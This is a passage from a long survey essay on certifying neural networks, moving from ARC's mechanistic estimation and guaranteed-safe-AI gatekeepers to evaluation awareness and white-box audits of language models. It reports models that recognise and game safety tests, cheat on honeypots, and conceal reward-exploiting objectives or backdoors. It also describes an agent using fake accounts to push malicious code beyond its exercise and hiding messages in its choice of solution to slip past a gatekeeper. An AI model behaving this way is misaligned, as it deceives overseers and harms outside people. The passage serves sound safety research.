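Obfuscation doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because an explanation could still exist. Whoever obfuscated the network has the original program and could describe it. But the explanation may be impossible to find from the weights alone, and Winer accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case. In response, ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. The process that produced an obfuscated network would contain the information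 hidden in the finished weights.

This reply seems right in principle, but it means that a certifier needs more than the weights. Someone has to observe the whole training run or keep a record that the certifier can trust, and a dishonest developer could prepare the weights elsewhere and present a false record. Even if the explaining algorithm works as hoped, it might double the cost of training. It also couldn't cover existing networks, and developers often build new products on a base model they trained earlier. Matolcsi thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch.

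Proofs are safer than estimates when a developer may be concealing something. If a developer hides a backdoor that violates the specification, a sound verifier may run out of time or return "unknown", but it can't certify that the network meets the specification unless its implementation has a bug. An estimate that misses structure in the network can be far too low and still look no different from an accurate one.

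### How anyone would find the explanations

Matolcsi left ARC after becoming very sceptical of its plans and, with ARC's support, published a detailed critique in 2025. At that time, ARC hoped to define a score for the quality of an explanation, then improve the explanation by gradient descent while the network trained. Matolcsi's main objection was that nobody knew how to define the score.

Some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

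A related difficulty is deciding how to use limited computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A score that rewards deeper explanations could make the search use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reaches anything relevant to deception. ARC had considered starting from a detector of catastrophic outputs and working backwards to the parts of the model that matter, but Matolcsi knew of no method for doing so. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at roughly zero, while others at ARC usually put it at 10–20%.

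In 2026, ARC dropped the distinction that caused this problem. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from outside. For example, a chess program becomes less likely to win when it loses its queen. ARC once thought an explanation might have to take this as given, but now expects a mechanistic estimator to predict the size of the effect more accurately than playing a comparable number of games would.

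The allocation problem is also supposed to disappear. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, would describe all the structure that training put there. It could omit the endless unstructured details of the network's behaviour, since the estimator would work those out given more time on a question. A very specific question might need a little extra advice.

This position is better than the earlier one because we could tell if it failed. If ARC can't explain a chess program, it can no longer blame brute facts about the world. But the position replaces a missing definition with a much larger task, and ARC concedes that this makes the plan look far more ambitious. It also postpones the question of how to separate facts about real-world data from facts about the network.

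### Results on trained networks so far

ARC's most advanced theoretical work on training concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Even here, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work. It instead proposes approximating the network by a polynomial and storing tables of the coefficients in the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit within the permitted length, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator must then add up an infinite series of combinations of these tables. In November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was extremely wide, but it was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

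For deeper networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far given only an outline, in which an algorithm would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled numbers.

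Experiments on fully trained networks have used extremely small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. ARC counts a network as explained when ARC has a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ARC describes three recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. It fully understands the smallest network, which reads lists of two numbers, but not the largest, which reads lists of ten and has only 432 weights.

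In mid-2026 replies under *Returning to ARC*, ARC was more pessimistic. It said that it couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks in the exhaustive sense it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Presumably, ARC doesn't count working through one tiny network as having a method. For comparison, Gross and colleagues gave useful proofs for networks with about 8,300 weights, although proving high accuracy is less demanding than producing an estimate that matches sampling at every budget.

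According to Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, the plan depends on good explanations existing and on finding them being not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second a less than even chance. Christiano estimates an overall chance of about 10% that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

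## Specifications, input data and the system around the network

Even the best analysis of a network's weights needs information that the weights don't contain. A verifier needs a specification, an estimator needs a distribution of inputs, and a certifier who cares about car crashes needs to know how the network's outputs affect the car.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Requirements are easiest to state for a controller with physical inputs. For example, Cheng and colleagues' rule about vehicles on the left is a simple inequality because the highway network takes positions and speeds as inputs. Such a formula may still be wrong, as the ACAS Xu team decided about one of its ten properties, but engineers can read it and argue about it.

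For an image classifier, the equivalent would be "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the answer is 'pedestrian'". But nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and such a definition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, describes machine learning as a way to do tasks that are difficult for conventional programs. The lack of a specification is therefore often the reason for using a network.

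The white paper lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification, alongside the quality and representativeness of the data. The two are closely related. A reviewer can compare a conventional program's instructions with a requirement, but a trained network's behaviour comes mostly from examples, which also have to take the place of a written requirement.

Some useful requirements compare two runs of the same network, so nobody has to define the right answer. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can prove that a credit network's decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as the applicant's sex, changes. It can also prove that similar applicants get similar decisions, over continuous ranges of inputs instead of a fixed list of people. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition's original specification language couldn't express properties that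 use a network more than once. Its developers released a new version in 2026 to fix this and other gaps. Requirements that compare runs still leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, since a network that rejects every applicant passes both fairness checks.

### What proofs around test images leave out

Image verification usually uses labelled examples in place of the missing definition, so each proof covers only the images close to one example.

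This is a very small set. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the permitted images form a box with sides at most 0.2 long, which fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^-548, of the space of all images. Ten thousand such boxes fill at most 10^-544. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the volume exaggerates the problem, but many ordinary digits lie outside the boxes too. Moving a 7 sideways by one pixel changes pixels along one edge of the stroke from ink to background, a change of far more than 0.1, so a proof about the original image doesn't cover the shifted one.

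Proofs of robustness around test images support only a statistical estimate for new images. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 98.5% of 10,000 randomly chosen test digits. The chance that it could also prove robustness for a new digit from the same source is then about 98.5%, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. This estimate is not valid for a digit from a different source.

A system could instead run the verifier on every image as it arrives. That would remove the sampling step for robustness, although it would often take too long. It would also show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

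### How often each input occurs

A network's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on its weights. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of questions about relationships and 0.01% of questions about homework. If users ask equally often about both, it fails on about 0.5% of questions. If only a tenth of the questions are about relationships and the rest are about homework, the same chatbot, with the same weights, fails on about 0.11%.

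Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that nobody can deduce such proportions, so someone has to measure them. ARC would therefore allow sampling from the world but not from the model. Winer's reason is that training has adjusted the model's weights to make its behaviour look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has adjusted nature that way.

In Winer's simplest example, the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses T sampled inputs to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output for that distribution from the weights. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does when a tester runs the network on the same inputs, but is smaller by a constant factor.

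The size of that factor depends on the question. For a single ReLU unit whose inputs have true mean 0 and variance 1, with many samples, running them through the unit gives an expected squared error of about 0.34/T, and estimating the mean first gives 0.25/T. If the question is how often the input exceeds 3, the errors are about 0.00135/T and 0.00002/T, a reduction by a factor of nearly 70.

The larger gain relies on the normal curve being right in a region with hardly any samples. If the real inputs have a fatter tail, collecting more of them won't correct the estimate. RoMA's fitted curve has the same weakness, though it describes the network's scores rather than the inputs. For more complicated inputs, Winer mentions describing the distribution with a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, but a certifier would then have to assess that network too.

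ARC's distinction seems sound when the source of the inputs doesn't react to the network, as with weather and sensor noise, but it is weaker for a chatbot. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data, but this doesn't cover an attacker who writes unusual prompts after the certifier has finished sampling. The network also affects its own inputs, because a chatbot's answer influences the user's next question and a steering decision determines what the camera sees next. A sample that engineers collected with one network may therefore not represent the inputs its replacement will receive.

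Rare inputs are difficult too. If a certain kind of request is missing from a million independently sampled conversations, the 3/n rule shows only that it occurs in fewer than about three conversations in a million. If analysis showed which inputs cause failures, the certifier could measure how often those inputs occur, or require the developer to block them, without waiting for a failure.

Sampling inputs without running the network on them isn't black-box testing, so ARC's concession doesn't refute the strong form of the claim. But the certificate then can't be more reliable than the data about the inputs. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

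### Certifying average error from the training data

Generalisation bounds, which come from learning theory, give an upper limit on a network's average error on new inputs without a separate test set. The error on the training examples usually underestimates this average, because training fits the weights to those examples. A generalisation bound limits the size of the underestimate.

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for a network fixed in advance. Under it, the chance that the average error on n examples is t or more below the true error is at most e^(−2nt²). But training uses the examples to choose the network, so the bound has to hold for every network that training might have chosen.

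The solution is to divide up the permitted chance of a wrong bound, δ, before looking at the data. Under a code fixed beforehand, every possible network has a description of some number of bits, b, and gets a share of δ/2^b. With a suitable code, the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the share and solving for t gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

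A network that compresses well therefore gets a better guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks that draw their weights at random, and measure how far training moves the distribution of weights from a prior chosen beforehand. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that any training method can be used, because the bound depends only on the network's probability under the prior and its performance on the data.

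The table shows how much the formula adds to the measured error at 95% confidence. The first three rows use 1.2 million examples, about the size of the ImageNet training set.

| Network | Description | Examples | Added to the measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights, uncompressed | 320 million bits | 1.2 million | over 100 percentage points |
| compressed | 1 million bits | 1.2 million | 54 points |
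| compressed further | 100,000 bits | 1.2 million | 17 points |
| any network, separate test set | not needed | 10,000 | 1.2 points |

The first bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds in most attempts on large language models to the enormous number of weights. The bound in the last row is much better than the others because the test examples played no part in choosing the network, so it includes no penalty for that choice. A developer who can spare 10,000 fresh examples would normally learn more from testing on them.

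Generalization bounds for real networks have improved a good deal. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews earlier results, including a 2022 compression method that gave an upper bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small image classifier. Later researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA 2, a family of large language models, by storing the weights with fewer bits and fine-tuning the models.

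*Requential Coding* (2026) goes further with a compression method that uses self-generated training data. For models of different sizes trained once on two billion tokens, its bound improved as the models got larger, in step with their real test loss. Bounds from rounding the weights were competitive only for small models trained for unusually long. This is good evidence that large models can be simpler than their number of weights suggests. But the bounds concern next-token prediction, and a model that predicts text very well can still give dangerous advice.

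The penalty can be much smaller if a developer chooses a pretrained model before seeing the new data and uses that data only to adjust it, because the description then needs to cover only the adjustment. For example, choosing a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 300 bits. The formula then adds about 10 percentage points to the error with 10,000 examples, but more than 100 points with 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* therefore uses a more informative prior, which gives shorter descriptions to more likely prompts.

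All these bounds depend on assumptions about the data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such a bound to models that grade answers and assumes that the examples are independent and come from the distribution the bound describes. The error measure must also have a known range. Many bounds hold only for a compressed or randomised version of the network, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

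A generalisation bound uses the weights only to measure how simple the network is. It combines that measure with the training error, which comes from running the network on examples, to bound the error on untried inputs. It therefore does little to help a certifier avoid black-box evidence.

### Verifying a controller and its surroundings together

A controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with the physical system it controls, which engineers call the plant.

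Suppose x is a drone's tilt, which should return to 0. Left alone, the tilt grows by 20% at each step, and the controller can add a correction u:

next x = 1.2·x + u

A network with two hidden units can compute u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. The next x is then 0.2·x, so the tilt shrinks.

A Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, proves this for all future steps at once. Here V(x) = |x| works because it falls by 80% with each step. The engineer only has to prove that V falls in a single step from every starting point, which is an ordinary specification. Since |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), V is a small ReLU network, and the verifier can treat controller, plant and V as one larger network.

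For more complicated systems, people usually can't guess V, but researchers can train a second network to serve as V. The training can use sampled states, because the verifier then checks the result for every state in the range. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann points out that checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding it.

Another approach calculates the set of states that the system could reach after each step. Tumlin and colleagues' tool does this for plants described by linear or nonlinear differential equations, and for hybrid systems that switch between several sets of equations. The approach needs no Lyapunov function, but the proof covers only the chosen number of steps. The calculated sets can also grow from step to step because each is slightly too large.

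Both proofs are about the equations, and engineers have to check separately whether the equations are right. If the tilt sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the next x is 0.2·x plus or minus 0.1. V is then certain to fall only while |x| is above 0.125, so the drone settles near level but may not become exactly level. If the equation is wrong and the tilt really grows by 110% per step instead of 20%, the same controller gives a next x of 1.1·x and the drone tips over, although the proof about the original equation is still correct.

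Engineers can allow for such errors by giving the verifier ranges of values. A proof for every growth rate between 10% and 50% would cover any drone in that range, but only measurements can show that a particular drone is in it. If the controller gets the tilt from a camera, the proof needs a limit on the error of the network that interprets the image, and engineers again face the problem of specifying images.

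A safety certificate may not need to include any claim about the network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a monitor switches to a simple backup controller before the main controller can take the system somewhere from which the backup can't recover. Suppose the correction u can't exceed 1 in either direction. The backup can then reduce the tilt x whenever it is below 5, because 1.2·x − 1 is less than x there. The monitor predicts the result of each correction the network outputs, and uses the backup's correction instead if the tilt would leave a range slightly smaller than the one in which the backup can recover.

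The safety proof covers the monitor, the backup and the equation for the drone's motion. The network can be any size, and nobody has to test it or analyse its weights to show that the drone won't tip over. This approach works well if a simple backup exists and danger is easy to define. The proof doesn't show that the network flies the drone well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a similar arrangement for powerful AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

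- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Steve Omohundro, a co-author, agrees in a comment under Ammann's reply to critics that proofs about the weights are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The system may use any method to find solutions, but it must supply a proof with each one, and the gatekeeper lets through only solutions with valid proofs. The proposal moves most of the work from analysing the network to describing the world.

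A gatekeeper must also guard against a system that hides messages in its choice among acceptable solutions. If 1,024 schedules all satisfy the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline to answer.

Critics object that no proof can show that the world model is faithful. Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people care about most involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would mean simulating the virus inside a whole human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA sequences safe would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

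Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be deliberately cautious, for instance by predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, one could reject any virus with a protein that can help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

Caution makes the modelling much easier but doesn't fully answer the objection. A cautious model is sound only if the real world always stays within its limits, and the evidence for that comes from observation. The virus check also assumes that a sequence can do harm only by entering a cell, but one that codes for a toxin might be dangerous without doing so. If an assumption like this is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

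Omohundro proposes a different specification for DNA synthesis. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to refuse all others. Comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology, so this specification is easy to state and check. But experts would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the list would exclude any new sequence until they approved it.

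Ammann also proposes checking the world model during use and switching the system to a safer mode if observations stop matching the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because it makes sense to prove what follows from a model and then watch for signs that the model is wrong. But the assurance still depends on the model being right, and a monitor may notice a mismatch too late if the harm is sudden.

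World models could also be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that an agent improves as it acts and that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the error of a simplified model can be measured. These measurements come from situations the agent has met, so applying them to new situations requires the same kind of inference as testing.

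The two sides disagree less about where the method applies. Ammann accepts that it is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for safety to be specified formally, and expects it to suit well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates stress such closed domains when they discuss the method's feasibility, but talk about powerful AI in general when they discuss its importance. In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

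*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more favourable to the research but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

The largest test of the idea, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set up by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with Dalrymple as director, has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were likely to gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It still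 supports the existing projects. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains to help model those chains mathematically, which gives some idea of the effort needed to build a world model before proving anything about it.

By May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director. The revised plan moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before.

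Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs less of a world model. Ammann cites HACMS, an American programme in which formally verified components of real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. A success would show that AI can produce trustworthy software, but it would do little to settle whether a neural network that acts in the physical world can be certified.

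Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check with particular care.

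## Internal evidence about large language models

Nobody can write a formal specification for much of what people want from a language model, such as not deceiving its users. Developers mostly rely instead on behavioural tests, in which they put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. These tests give weaker evidence about a language model than about an image classifier, because a capable language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

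### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and the 3/n rule shows how much damage it can do. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of real tasks, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It then fails a test with probability p·(1 − r), so n clean tests give a 95% limit of

p ≤ 3 / (n·(1 − r))

If a model passes a thousand tests and never recognises that it is being tested, the tester can put an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. The limit rises to 3% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and there is no limit if it recognises all of them. The tester therefore also has to know what fraction of the tests the model recognises, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

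Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard way to measure how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each benchmark is to recognise. The second measurement could help testers avoid the benchmarks that models recognise most easily.

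Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, apparently changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a honeypot, a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same sentence reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws, which suggests that its good results on honeypots come partly from spotting them. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

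In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

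The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's sentence also contained a hint about the purpose of the test. These six models did worse in tests than in real work, which is reassuring about them. But the difference means that test results don't carry over directly to real use, and a certifier can't assume that the next model will also do better in real work.

A model's awareness of being tested can also make a good result impossible to interpret. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's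 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could have noticed the test. Repeating the same test wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### What auditors can see

Casper and colleagues give a further reason to distrust black-box audits. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Their paper sets out what each kind of access lets an auditor do:

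| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | run test sets, write attacks by hand |
| Output probabilities | guide attacks by the model's confidence |
| Gradients | follow the gradient towards a failure |
| Weights and activations | attack the activations directly, study the mechanism |
| Further training | search for dormant abilities |
| Data, code and documents | check how the developer built and tested the model |

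Attacking a model's activations and training it further are the most relevant methods when the model recognises tests. An auditor who can't find the prompt that triggers a behaviour may still be able to produce it by altering the activations. And if a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had most of it already, even if it didn't show it in the tests.

Developers worry that outsiders will leak or copy the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights.

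When the paper appeared in 2024, outside audits of leading models relied, as far as was publicly known, on queries and limited documentation. Auditors now see much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other material. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded outside evaluators.

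Giving auditors more access has not led to more public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the auditors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a certificate needs evidence that third parties can check, and here they have to take METR's word.

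Gyges thinks METR's assurances aren't enough (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Access to the weights wouldn't remove these ties or stop Anthropic from revoking METR's authority.

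### Probes, autoencoders and steering

An auditor who has a model's weights can record its activations as it processes a text. Each recording is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers have three common ways of getting evidence from it.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that reads the activations. It calculates a score

s = w·a + b

and raises an alarm if s is positive. To build a lie detector, researchers collect the activations for true and false statements, and fit w and b so that the score separates them. They then try the probe on examples they held back. If it catches all of 1,000 held-back lies, the 3/n rule limits its miss rate to 0.3%, but only for lies of that kind. The easiest way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie. A model that deceives people for reasons of its own might do so with different activations, and nobody has 1,000 labelled examples of that.

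A **sparse autoencoder** looks for structure without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(E·a + c)
â = D·f + d

Training adjusts E, D, c and d to make the rebuilt activations â close to a while keeping few features active. Someone then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature, for example "flattery". Both steps depend on the sampled texts, so a feature that is active only in rare situations may never get a name, or the autoencoder may not learn it at all. The features also leave the difference between a and â unexplained, and that difference could contain what the auditor is looking for.

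**Steering** means changing a model's activations and observing the effect. Suppose two of the activations average (2, 1) on texts that look like tests and (0.5, 1) on ordinary ones. The difference, (1.5, 0), is a crude direction for "this is a test". Subtracting it during a run turns (2.2, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.7), which may suppress the model's recognition of the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its earlier good behaviour depended on recognising the test. This is better evidence than a correlation because the auditor intervenes on the cause. But the auditor found the direction by averaging over examples, and still has to run the steered model on prompts and count failures. If the failures don't increase, the direction may have been the wrong one.

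*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into sentences. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words, and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the activations the description must contain. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

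All of these tools require white-box access, but the evidence they provide is statistical, because it rests on the assumption that a pattern found in sampled texts will hold in others.

Interpretability tools can also find patterns that mean nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis detected responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. An auditor could at least run the same tool on a randomised copy of the model and discount whatever it finds in both.

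### Audits with a planted objective

The most direct way to assess these tools is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal this. They gave it to four teams that didn't know what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

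This is encouraging, but three successes are a small sample. If the true chance of missing such an objective were 63%, all three teams would still find it 5% of the time. The teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other objectives. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and some of their evidence came from searching the data, so the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed.

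Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than agents using other methods, and they could succeed without access to the training data.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) take a model that was trained further to have a backdoor or other hidden behaviour, and start by comparing each neuron's weights with those of the same neuron in the original model. The neurons that changed help an auditor find the behaviour. This is closer to white-box analysis, though auditors still interpret the neurons partly from the texts that activate them. It also requires a trusted original, so it suits changes made late in training better than problems that were there from the start.

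The same study found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appear only to hide it. Models treated with those methods would pass a black-box safety test. Internal evidence is most useful here because it can disprove a reassuring test result, even if it can't confirm one.

### What Anthropic's reports use, and METR's review

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it describes a new model's abilities and risks, now include internal evidence. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used translated activations to look for safety problems. They found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Tests that rely on the model's output would have missed these cases.

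For the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcript of each automated test, and a judge model scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness seems to have affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

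cheema objects that the card doesn't tell readers what those choices were. If awareness makes the model behave better, the tests understate the risk, and if it makes the model play along with an obviously artificial scene, they may overstate it. The card gives little or no estimate of either the direction or the size of the effect. For a certifier this is the number that matters, and steering could supply at least a rough version of it.

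One of the central claims of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (aims that conflict with the developer's) that pervades their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment. The first two are inferences from other networks, so they are weakest if a new model differs from those networks. The report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes.

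Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

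The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company promised later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that Anthropic's tests could have missed misaligned reasoning, but that the risk was low given what the models could do. An argument from limited capability can be sound, and black-box tests can support it as long as the model doesn't hide its abilities. But the argument stops working once models become capable enough, which may happen soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been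 low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. In 2026, several groups argued that this view was too pessimistic.

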